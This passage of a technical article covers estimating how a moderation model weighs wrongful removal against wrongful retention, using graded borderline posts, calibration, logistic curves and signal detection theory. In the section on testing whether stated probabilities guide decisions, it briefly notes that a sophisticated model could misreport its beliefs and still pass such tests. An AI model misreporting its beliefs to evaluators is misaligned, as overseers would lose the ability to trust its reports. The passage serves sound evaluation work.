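Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.2 gives the number of decisions an observer needs. Let ε be the acceptable error in the threshold and δ the acceptable chance of missing by more than that (this δ is unrelated to the item difficulty above). Let p_c be the density of posts near the threshold, meaning that a randomly drawn post has at least a p_c × ε chance of falling within ε above the threshold, and the same chance of falling within ε below it. The observer needs m decisions, where

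m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

In the proof, the observer picks any threshold that fits all the decisions. This estimate can be more than ε too high only if no post in the sample fell within ε above the true threshold, since the moderator would have removed such a post and that removal would have ruled out the estimate. The chance that all m posts miss that interval is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m, which is less than e^(−m p_c ε). The same bound applies to an estimate more than ε too low. The chance of an error larger than ε in either direction is therefore at most 2e^(−m p_c ε), and requiring this to be at most δ gives the formula.

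With δ set at 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of posts:

| Density near the threshold | Share of posts within 0.05 on each side | Posts needed for ε = 0.05 | Posts needed for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (mostly clear posts) | 1% | 369 | 1,845 |
| 1 (posts spread evenly from 0 to 1) | 5% | 74 | 369 |
| 5 (all posts within 0.1 of the threshold) | 25% | 15 | 74 |

An evaluator needs more precision when the threshold is low, because R changes faster there. To keep R within a quarter of its true value, ε can be about 0.056 for a threshold of 0.5 but only about 0.018 for a threshold of 0.1. At a density of 1, that means 67 posts for the 0.5 threshold and 201 for the 0.1 threshold.

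Laidlaw and Russell's Corollary 4.12 makes precise the earlier point that clear posts give no information about R. If every post has a violation probability of 0 or 1, then for any method and any ε below 0.25, there is some threshold that the method's estimate misses by at least ε at least half the time, however many decisions it uses. Moderators with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 would make the same decisions on these posts, so no estimate based on those decisions can be close to both thresholds.

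The theorem assumes that posts arrive at random, that the observer knows each p exactly and that the moderator never deviates from its threshold. An evaluator testing a language model can choose the posts instead. If the other two assumptions held, the evaluator could start with a post with p = 0.5, move to 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the interval. Four posts would then locate the threshold to within about 0.03.

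Real decisions are noisier. If a model removes a post with a 0.3 probability of violation and keeps one at 0.6, no threshold fits both decisions, and the theorem's method gives no answer. The evaluator must then estimate the probability of violation at which removal becomes more likely than not. This takes more decisions than the noiseless formula gives, so a figure such as 74 is best treated as a rough starting point.

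### Designing the set

Since the evaluator doesn't know the threshold in advance, they can start with a small pilot using posts from the whole range. If the model keeps most posts with a 0.15 probability of violation and removes most at 0.3, the main set should have many posts between about 0.1 and 0.35. It should also include some clear cases. These help little in estimating R, but if the model keeps a post that every judge considers a violation, it has probably misunderstood the policy, which makes its other decisions hard to interpret.

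Finding enough borderline posts among ordinary ones takes some work. Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on a pilot set of 4,000 labelled comments, used them to score 54 million comments and sampled from five bins. They avoided selecting comments by slurs or hashtags, because a model trained on such data can learn to rely on those terms. The same approach could find candidates for a borderline set, and a panel could then supply the probabilities. The sampling weights would have to change, because Kennedy and colleagues wanted to cover all levels of severity and so took relatively few comments with middling scores, where many borderline posts probably lie.

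Writing the posts gives the evaluator more control. The evaluator can create minimal pairs, which are two posts that differ in one detail, so any difference in the model's decisions must come from that detail or from chance. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, generated 210,000 synthetic posts by varying the slur, the topic, the author's race and gender, the replies and other attributes. People and six reasoning models saw two posts at a time and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide and the models produced 51% to 306% more reasoning text. A slur in only one post makes the choice easy, so a borderline set shouldn't rely on slurs to separate likely violations from unlikely ones.

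Davidson's posts are a useful template, but asking a model to choose between two posts can't reveal its threshold for removal, because a moderator that removes posts on slight suspicion and one that waits for near certainty would both pick the likelier violation. The evaluator needs a separate decision to keep or remove each post. The posts should also differ in details that affect whether the rule applies, but not how harmful a violation would be. Adding replies that suggest the target is in on the joke would do this, while replacing a mild slur with a vicious one would change both the likelihood of a violation and its harm.

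The panel and the model should read the same policy text, word for word, because p is the probability that a post violates that particular policy. Rules close to those of a large platform are safer than unusual ones. *GMP* (2026) tested more than 20 language models and found that they struggled to apply rules that contradicted what they had learned in training. A model that falls back on familiar rules will seem to have a strange threshold under the unusual ones.

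Posts should be similar in length and topic at every level of probability. If most of the likely violations concern immigration and most of the unlikely ones concern sport, a model that reacts only to topic will appear to respond to the probability of violation. Davidson kept all the posts similar in length and adjusted the analysis for the small remaining differences.

Finally, the model should not have seen the posts before. Anyone can download the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with its scores, so a model may have learned the labels of individual comments, and its decisions might then reproduce the dataset's cutoff. Ding and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but this doesn't catch reworded copies or show what a model saw in its original training. *GMP* rewrote and merged its items to reduce the problem, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee closed models never saw the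 source material. Rewriting is especially awkward for borderline posts, since a small change of wording can change the violation probability and make the original votes useless.

New posts and a new panel avoid these problems at a modest price. Kennedy and colleagues paid annotators $7 to answer all their questions about 26 comments, or about 27 cents per comment. At that rate, collecting 50 judgments per post would cost about $1,000 for 74 posts and about $5,000 for 369, before the recruitment platform's fees.

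## Measuring how likely the model thinks a violation is

Suppose 30% of the reference panel consider a post a violation, and a model removes it. The model may also put the chance of a violation at 30% but have a threshold low enough to remove the post, in which case it weighs wrongful retention at least 2.3 times as heavily as wrongful removal. Or it may weigh the two errors equally, which implies a threshold of 50%, and have overestimated the chance of a violation at 60%.

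Seeing more decisions doesn't necessarily help. Let p be the panel's probability and q the model's own estimate, and suppose the model always overstates the odds of a violation by a factor k:

q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

In terms of odds, the removal rule from earlier is q/(1 − q) ≥ 1/R. Substituting the line above, the model removes a post when

p / (1 − p) ≥ 1 / (kR)

An observer who has only the panel's probabilities and the model's decisions can therefore recover the product kR, but not R. An accurate model with a ratio of 4 and a model with a ratio of 1 that overstates the odds fourfold both have a product of 4, so they would make the same decision on every post.

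Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, give this as the reason for collecting a model's probabilities as well as its decisions. The cause of a bad decision also affects how a developer should fix it. In their work on emergency triage, they point out that a model that can't recognize an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, while one that weighs the errors badly needs explicit priorities. Likewise, telling a moderation model to give more weight to free expression is a poor remedy if it mistakes quotations of hate speech for hate speech.

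### Asking for a probability

The simplest way to measure q is to ask the model for it. The question in the triage study didn't mention how bad each kind of error would be, any thresholds, or what would happen next, because a model that knows a decision will follow might bias its answer. For moderation, the evaluator would give the model the policy and the post, and ask for the probability that the post violates the policy. The evaluator would then start a new conversation and ask the model to keep or remove the post.

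Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations stops either answer from influencing the other. This seems worthwhile because when Yamin and colleagues added a model's earlier probability to the prompt for a medical decision, the implied cost ratios changed substantially and models became less likely to defer. An evaluator who asks for both together may therefore be measuring a different policy from the one the model follows in ordinary use.

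A single stated probability seems to measure belief well in strong models but poorly in weak ones. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a party game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The paper then inferred one underlying degree of belief for each case and tested how well it predicted held-out answers. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers. The figure may be lower for moderation, which the paper did not test, because whether something violates a rule is partly a matter of interpretation.

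The wording of the question can also affect the probability a model states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared a plain question with one that told the model how they would score its probability. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, changing the wording changed the stated probabilities about as much as asking the same question again. For Llama-4 Scout, a smaller model, it changed them considerably more.

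### Repeating the question

A model may state a different probability each time it is asked, partly because its reasoning varies. Smolin and Wilder had two models produce five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when the probability and the decision followed the same reasoning.

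When the model reports its belief and makes its decision in separate conversations, it may decide from a somewhat different belief than the one it reported. Averaging several reports gives a steadier estimate of its typical belief, but in the medical tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that replacing a single report with the average of five changed the estimated cost ratios by less than 2%. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median ratios by at most 2.5%. Both checks only cover random error, so they would not detect a model that overstates the odds fourfold every time.

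An evaluator could instead ask "Does this post violate the policy?" many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability, as with a human panel. But that share measures how consistently the model answers, which can differ from how likely it thinks a violation is. A model that puts the probability at 0.6 might answer "yes" every time, making the share 1. Hu also tried using agreement among five sampled answers to identify a model's mistakes, and this worked less well than using the model's token probabilities.

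### The trap in label-token probabilities

Language models write text in small units called tokens, and before writing each one they compute a score for every token they could write next. If an evaluator has access to these scores, they can take the scores z for "remove" and "keep" and convert them into a probability:

s = e^(z_remove) / (e^(z_remove) + e^(z_keep))

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* to get probabilities from guard models, which normally output only a label. The method requires no extra question and gives a finely graded number. This makes s an appealing estimate of the model's violation probability, and one could then look for the value at which the model starts removing posts.

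That value is always 0.5, because a model set to output the more likely label writes "remove" exactly when s is above 0.5. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes this default as a threshold of 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives R = (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 for every model, whatever its priorities. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B would get the same ratio, even though Hu found that they err in opposite directions. Choosing labels at random in proportion to their probabilities doesn't help either, because the model would then remove half of the posts with an s of 0.5.

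The probability that a model writes "remove", s, shouldn't be used as its probability of a violation, because s already depends on how the model weighs the two errors. A model that considers a violation 30% likely, and treats wrongful retention as four times as bad as wrongful removal, should remove the post, and might well write "remove" with a probability of 0.95. Comparing s with the decision therefore can't reveal how the model weighs the errors.

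Two ways of using token probabilities avoid this problem. One is to read them from a separate question about whether the post violates the policy. The model can then switch from keeping to removing posts at a probability other than 0.5, although a general tendency to call things violations would also raise its "yes" probability. The other is to use s only to rank posts, and ask the panel how often posts with an s near 0.5 are violations. If the answer is 20%, the model's threshold for removal is a violation probability of 0.2 by the panel's standards.

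Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the label. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 model-dataset pairs, this change reversed whether token scores or stated probabilities were better calibrated. An evaluator should therefore report the exact prompt and the kind of probability used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends stating which kind of probability was used, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

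Stated confidence and token probabilities may each miss part of what the model acts on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Of the posts that it gives a 0.7 probability of being violations, about 70% should be violations. To check this with a reliability diagram, the evaluator sorts posts into bins by the model's probability, then plots each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis and the share of its posts that are violations on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points fall below it where a model overstates the chance of a violation.

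Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Most studies compute it from the model's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a post with a 0.2 chance of violation counts as a "keep" with a confidence of 0.8. For N posts, with n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For example, suppose a model labels 60 posts with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 75% right, and labels 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 55% right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

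This version of ECE has a serious flaw for estimating a cost ratio, because it can be zero even when the model overstates the chance of a violation for every post. Suppose a model assigns a violation probability of 0.8 to half of the posts and 0.2 to the other half, while the true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.1. Its confidence is always 0.8. It is right about 70% of the posts it removes and 90% of those it keeps, so its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero. An evaluator should therefore plot the violation probability itself, from 0 to 1, and look closely at the region where the model switches from keeping to removing.

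Averages can also hide differences between harmful and benign content. Hu reports a calibration error of 3% for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful items and 73% on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest overall errors (12.7%), even though it missed the most harmful content.

### How well calibrated moderation models are

In early tests, guard models were poorly calibrated. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets of user prompts and chatbot responses. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. The models were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%. Even a model that classified well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. The study left out commercial moderation endpoints because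 their scores can't simply be read as probabilities, which is also a good reason not to put a harassment score of 0.62 from such an endpoint into the formula for R.

Hu's more recent results for general-purpose models are no better. The models' token probabilities had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 12.6% and 36.8%. Their confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 were better calibrated for every model (4.0% to 18.9%), but token probabilities were better for ranking labels by how likely they were to be wrong. These are small open models, so the strongest current models may do better.

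Models that reason before they answer create a different problem: their scores can be too extreme to rank borderline posts. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, were zero or one. At that rate, only about one post in a borderline set of 500 would get a score in between.

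Chegini and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and measured the label probabilities at each point. In one example, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. A model has usually reached a conclusion by the time it writes its label, so the token probability reflects that conclusion more than the earlier uncertainty. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but when a fine-tuned safety classifier was limited to flagging 1% of safe items, reasoning reduced the share of unsafe items it caught from 40.0% to 13.8%.

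Moderation models don't have to produce such extreme scores. Na's own guard model, ResponseGuard, gives a verdict without written reasoning and had an ECE of 4.3%. For a reasoning model, though, a stated probability is probably the better choice, and it is the only choice when the developer hides token probabilities. But models may give the same few numbers to many different posts. When Chegini and colleagues allowed only 1% of safe items to be flagged, stated confidence caught no unsafe items on several datasets.

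### The own-belief ratio and the outcome ratio

A model's probabilities can differ from the panel's, so the same decisions can give two different cost ratios. The own-belief ratio uses the probability the model reports at the point where it switches from keeping posts to removing them. The outcome ratio uses the panel's probability for the same posts.

Suppose a model starts removing posts when it puts the chance of a violation at 0.5. The panel considers only 20% of the posts it puts at 0.5 to be violations. The own-belief ratio is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and the outcome ratio is (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. This model overstates the odds fourfold, as described at the start of this section. The table compares it with two others.

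| Model's stated probability at the switch | Panel's frequency for those posts | Own-belief ratio | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

The own-belief ratio is the better guide to the model's priorities because it shows how the model trades off the two errors given its own probability estimates. By that measure, the model in the top row favours neither error. The outcome ratio better describes the model's effects. The models in the top two rows are equally strict towards people with borderline posts, whether the cause is caution or misjudgment. The outcome ratio also fits the more cautious reading of inverse decision theory, which doesn't assume that the model weighs anything.

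If the own-belief ratio is 1 and the outcome ratio is 4, the model needs better estimates or a threshold that corrects for its bad ones. Yamin and colleagues suggest the second option for hospitals. Clinicians choose a target ratio, then use a sample of reviewed cases to find the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that comes closest to achieving it. A platform could do the same. For the model in the top row to have an outcome ratio of 1, the platform would need to remove posts only when the panel's probability is at least 0.5. Because the model overstates the odds fourfold, that corresponds to a stated probability of 0.8. With this threshold, the model would look biased towards keeping posts when judged by its own estimates, even though its decisions would treat the two errors equally.

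### What recalibration changes

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every probability by a single number T. For an overconfident model, T is above 1, which moves the probabilities towards 0.5. Hu found that the best values of T for general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and that scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any of their labels.

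Dividing the log-odds by T can change the cost ratio a great deal, however, because it replaces R with its T-th root. If a model switches to removal at a stated probability of 0.1, its own-belief ratio is 9. With T = 2, the 0.1 becomes 0.25 and the ratio falls to 3. With T = 9, the ratio is only about 1.3. Overconfidence may therefore account for most of an apparently extreme preference for avoiding wrongful retention.

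But temperature scaling can't correct the model that switches at a stated 0.5, because dividing log-odds of zero by T still gives zero. It can't fix the token-probability trap for the same reason. The evaluator needs a method that can shift the probabilities up or down as well as stretch them. Isotonic regression, for example, can fit any curve that never decreases, so it can map 0.5 to 0.2. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applied it to stated confidence and reduced ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032.

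Probabilities recalibrated to the panel's votes are no longer the ones the model reported, so a ratio computed from them is an outcome ratio. The evaluator should fit the correction on different posts from those used to estimate the ratio. Both sets should have a similar share of violations, because a curve fitted on posts that are half violations will generally overstate the chance of a violation where violations are rare.

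### Testing whether stated probabilities guide decisions

The own-belief ratio means little if the model's decisions don't depend on the probability it states. A model could state a plausible probability when asked but decide what to remove on some other basis. Yamin and colleagues developed two tests for this that don't require knowing how the model weighs wrongful removal against wrongful retention.

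One tests whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information that the model uses. Once an observer knows q, the decision should reveal nothing more about whether the post is a violation:

P(violation | q, decision) = P(violation | q)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 posts a 0.3 probability of being a violation, and 30 of them are violations, so it is perfectly calibrated on these posts. It removes 40 posts, of which 18 (45%) are violations, and keeps 60, of which 12 (20%) are violations. The model's decisions evidently reflect information that its stated probability, q, leaves out. An evaluator who relied on q would wrongly conclude that the model was deciding erratically among posts that were equally likely to be violations.

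The other test is whether decisions move with the stated probability, q. If a model can only keep or remove posts, the share it removes should not fall as q rises. Both tests are necessary because a model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would pass the information test.

The researchers ran the tests on four medical diagnosis tasks, using Llama-4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. The failures were often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for the others. The models did better on the other test. Decisions clearly moved with the stated probability in nine combinations, and the evidence was weaker in six. In the remaining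 one, Llama-4 Scout on childhood fever, decisions moved in the wrong direction.

Passing both tests would show that some roughly rational decision maker with the model's reported beliefs could have made the same decisions. It wouldn't prove that the model holds those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

A model's probabilities can also guide its decisions without being consistent with one another. Suppose a model assigns a 0.8 probability to a threatening comment being addressed to a friend. It estimates the probability of a violation at 0.05 if the target is a friend and 0.6 otherwise. Its overall estimate should then be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16. Yamin and colleagues ran the medical equivalent of this check and found that the models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical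 predictor. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check.

Similar evidence comes from outside medicine. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tracked models' beliefs and preferred actions while the models reasoned about moves in simple grid worlds. The models reported less uncertainty as they approached a decision, but individual changes in belief didn't consistently explain changes in the preferred action.

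An evaluator with a graded borderline set could run both of Yamin and colleagues' tests on moderation with little extra work, using a randomly drawn judge's vote as the outcome for each post. If a model failed badly, its own-belief ratio would be hard to interpret, but the outcome ratio would still be usable because an evaluator can calculate it from the panel's votes and the model's decisions alone.

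## Estimating the cost ratio from removal decisions

Once every post in the graded set has a violation probability, the evaluator can compare those probabilities with the model's decisions to find where it switches from keeping posts to removing them. If the model kept every post up to 0.28 and removed every post from 0.33 upwards, its threshold would lie between these values, which would put R between about 2.0 and 2.6. Most models probably don't switch so abruptly. One might remove 12% of posts with a violation probability of 0.1, 27% of those at 0.2, 50% of those at 0.3 and 73% of those at 0.4. In that case, the evaluator has to fit a curve to the decisions and find the violation probability at which the removal rate crosses 50%.

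### Fitting a removal curve

The usual choice is a logistic curve:

Pr(remove) = σ(a + bp), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With the panel's probabilities as p, the curve gives the outcome ratio. With the model's own probabilities, it gives the own-belief ratio.

To get from a and b to the error costs, Yamin and colleagues use a random utility model, a standard tool in economics for choices that are only partly predictable. In the moderation version, removing a post has its usual expected cost, (1 − p)C_R, plus a random amount, and keeping it has an expected cost of pC_K plus another random amount. The model chooses whichever total is lower. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale λ, the chance of removal is

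Pr(remove) = σ( [pC_K − (1 − p)C_R] / λ )

Matching this to the logistic curve gives a = −C_R/λ and b = (C_R + C_K)/λ. Dividing one by the other eliminates λ:

−a/b = C_R / (C_R + C_K) = t

So the curve crosses 50% at the removal threshold. The percentages above come from a curve with a = −3 and b = 10. Its threshold is 3/10 = 0.3, and R is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33.

A larger slope b means less noisy decisions. A model with a = −30 and b = 100 has the same threshold and cost ratio, but it would remove almost nothing at 0.2 and almost everything at 0.4. The decisions reveal only the ratio of the costs, because multiplying the costs and the noise by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix the scale at 1. They also estimate a deferral cost, because their models could defer a diagnosis. When the only options are to keep or remove, the method reduces to ordinary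 logistic regression.

The noise term covers everything other than p that affects a decision, such as a post's topic, its wording, or randomness in how the model generates text. The method assumes that these influences favour removal and retention equally on average. A consistent bias towards the word "remove" would change a, and the evaluator would mistake that bias for a difference in costs.

Laidlaw and Russell object that models of this kind treat every mistake as random, so they can't represent a decision maker who errs systematically. They also find random error implausible in clear cases, since nobody expects an emergency doctor to leave some obvious heart attacks untreated by chance. The curve with a = −3 has this problem, because it predicts that the model removes 5% of posts that certainly don't violate the policy. An evaluator can avoid it by using the log-odds of a violation instead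 of the probability:

Pr(remove) = σ(a + b ln[p / (1 − p)])

This curve falls to zero at p = 0, and R is e^(a/b). It suits a model whose noise lies in judging the post rather than in weighing the costs. Fitting both curves seems sensible. If they give very different ratios, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve, probably because too few posts lie near the threshold.

Errors in p can also bias the estimated ratio. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and four judges vote on each post. The posts that one judge in four votes "violates" then have an average true probability of one third, not one quarter, because a low share is more often an underestimate than an overestimate. A model with a threshold of one third has a ratio of 2, but it would appear to switch from keeping posts to removing them at about 0.25, which gives a ratio of 3. With 50 judges per post,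 the estimated ratio would be about 2.06. Small panels therefore make a model's leaning look stronger than it is, unless the evaluator chooses a set of posts whose true probabilities are centred on the threshold.

### Repeated answers and margins of error

A language model may label the same post differently on different occasions. Asking about each post ten times shows how much of the noise comes from this randomness and how much from differences between posts. But repeated answers are a poor substitute for more posts. Fifty posts with ten answers each yield 500 answers, but a phrase that strongly affects the model's decision on one post will skew all ten answers about it in the same direction.

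Yamin and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals for their ratios. To compute one here, the evaluator samples posts with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, refits the curve, and records R. The evaluator repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. Each draw should keep all answers about a post together, since treating ten answers about one post as ten separate posts would make the interval too narrow. For an outcome ratio, the evaluator should also redraw the panel's votes, because the probabilities are estimated from them.

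For the model with a = −3 and b = 10, 200 posts spread evenly from 0 to 1, with one answer each, would give an interval for t of about 0.25 to 0.35. That puts R between 1.9 and 2.9, which is precise enough for most purposes. An equally noisy model with a threshold of 0.1 would give an interval for t of about 0.04 to 0.16, which puts R between 5 and 24.

Part of the difference arises because fewer posts lie below a threshold of 0.1. The rest arises because R changes faster when t is low:

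| Range for t | Range for R | Highest R divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.2 to 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 19 to 5.7 | 3.4 |

For small errors, the proportional change in R is the error in t divided by t(1 − t). An error of one percentage point changes R by about 4% when t is 0.5, by 11% when t is 0.1 and by about 50% when t is 0.02. An estimated R of 50 is therefore hard to distinguish from one of 30 or 100. Reporting t alongside R and plotting ratios on a logarithmic scale both help.

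### When the switch lies outside the data

A fitted curve gives a threshold even if the set contains no posts near it. Suppose the lowest violation probability in the set is 0.2, and the model removes 80% of posts at 0.2 and 90% at 0.4. The logistic curve through these two points crosses 50% at a probability of −0.14, which is impossible. The log-odds curve through the same points crosses at about 0.045, giving a ratio of 21. Neither figure is very reliable, because the decisions show only that the threshold is below 0.2, so R is above 4. To narrow the range, the evaluator has to add posts less likely to be violations.

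Yamin and colleagues met a similar problem in their medical tasks. Some models deferred almost every case, so the estimated cost of deferral, relative to a false positive, was close to zero. Such an estimate shows that the cost the model assigned to deferral was low, but its exact value remains uncertain. Likewise, if a moderation model removed nearly everything, the estimated ratio would be very high, but its exact size would be uncertain.

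The software also can't find a best estimate of the slope if the model keeps everything up to 0.28 and removes everything from 0.33 upwards, because a steeper curve always fits better. The evaluator can then report that the switch happens somewhere between those two values.

### Estimating from error rates alone

Many published tests give only error rates, with no probability for each post. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a way to estimate R from these error rates. The theory separates how well a judge can tell two classes apart from how much evidence the judge requires.

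The theory assumes that each post gives the model some amount of evidence for a violation. This evidence follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2 for permitted posts and one of the same width centred on d′/2 for violating posts. The distance between the centres, d′, is the model's sensitivity. The model removes a post if the evidence exceeds a cutoff, c, called its criterion. A positive c means that the model removes a post only when the evidence is strong.

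Let H be the share of violating posts that the model removes, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of permitted posts that it removes. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. The assumptions imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting and adding these equations gives

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

To get from the criterion to a cost ratio, the evaluator needs the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, β. This is how many times more often evidence of exactly that strength comes from a violating post than from a permitted one. For two bell curves of equal width, ln β = c × d′. Multiplying β by the odds of a violation before reading the post, π/(1 − π), gives the odds of a violation at the cutoff. Here π is the base rate that the model assumes. A model that minimizes expected cost switches when these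 odds equal 1/R, so

R = (1 − π) / (πβ)

Suppose a model labels 100 violating and 100 permitted posts as follows:

| | Violating posts | Permitted posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 90 | 20 |
| **Kept** | 10 | 80 |

Then z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.2) = −0.84, so d′ is 2.12, c is −0.22 and ln β is −0.47, which makes β about 0.63. If the model's prior probability of a violation is 0.5, R is 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The 95% interval for R, which accounts only for sampling error, is roughly 1.0 to 2.6.

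The same formulas apply to the four models from Hu's benchmark, where about half of the items were harmful:

| Model | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c | R if π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.25 | −0.23 | 1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.16 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | −1.23 | 1.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged far more benign items than Qwen2.5-32B, yet their estimated ratios are almost the same. According to the theory, Llama-3.1-8B can hardly tell the two classes apart, so it should treat nearly every item as about 50% likely to be harmful. Even a mild preference for removal would then lead it to remove almost everything. The model may instead just tend to answer "unsafe", and the formula can't distinguish between these two explanations.

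### The base rate the model assumes

The model in the worked example labels one post at a time, so it has no information that half of the test posts are violations. If its decisions are based on a violation rate of 10%, the same 90 correct and 20 wrongful removals imply a cost ratio of about 14 instead of 1.6. At 0.29%, the rate of hateful tweets in the large Twitter sample, the ratio is about 550.

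The ratio rises because a model that estimates that very few posts break the rules will remove one on modest evidence only if it gives wrongful retention much more weight than wrongful removal. If its estimate were higher, it could make the same decisions without weighting wrongful retention so heavily.

An evaluator can't tell from error rates which base rate the model assumes. The evaluator can use the prompt to tell the model what share of items are violations, but would then need to check that its decisions respond to this figure. Otherwise, it is most honest to report the ratios for a range of plausible base rates. The own-belief ratio avoids this problem because the model's stated probabilities already reflect whatever base rate it assumes.

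### When one class has more variable evidence

The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same variance for violating and permitted posts. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that a similar assumption fails when language models answer factual questions. The evidence in that study was the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and its variance differed between correct and incorrect answers. The study used 168,000 answers from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

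Moving a cutoff along the evidence produces a series of values for H and FA. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation of the evidence for incorrect answers divided by that for correct ones. The slope is 1 if the evidence is equally variable in both classes. Cacioli found slopes below 1, meaning that the evidence varied more for correct answers, in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words). Most slopes were between 0.5 and 0.8. Cacioli suggests this is because models know some correct answers firmly and others only barely.

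Moderation could well show the same pattern, because some violations are explicit threats and others are coded remarks. The likelihood ratio at the cutoff then becomes

ln β = ln s + ½ [z(FA)² − z(H)²]

The second term is equal to c × d′ as defined earlier, so the correction amounts to dividing the earlier estimate of R by s. With a slope of 0.57, which Cacioli found for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the worked example's ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.8. For gpt-5.4-mini, it would rise from 0.6 to 1.1, which reverses the direction. (Strictly, the best rule would also remove posts with extremely weak evidence, but in the worked example hardly any posts are that far out.)

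The evaluator can't estimate s from a single pair of error rates and needs several cutoffs, for instance from a confidence rating on each label. Changing the temperature is not a good way to get them. In Cacioli's experiment, a higher temperature moved the criterion, but it also made the answers less accurate and the evidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answers didn't shift the criterion in a graded way.

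Even with several cutoffs, s can be hard to estimate precisely. For the Llama-3-8B base model on one set of questions, the plotted slope was 0.78, but fitting the full bell-curve model gave 1.17. Dividing by 0.78 would put the worked example's ratio at 2.0, while dividing by 1.17 would put it at 1.4. Cacioli attributes discrepancies like this to evidence that doesn't quite follow bell curves. These slopes would need to be measured again for moderation, but they show that an estimate close to 1 is weak evidence about which error a model treats as worse.

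### Bounds that need no bell curves

An evaluator can drop the assumptions about evidence and ask only whether the model could have lowered its costs by reversing all its decisions of one kind. In the worked example, the model removed 90 violating and 20 permitted posts. Keeping all 110 would have avoided 20 wrongful removals but caused 90 wrongful retentions. If the model minimizes its costs, this can't have been an improvement:

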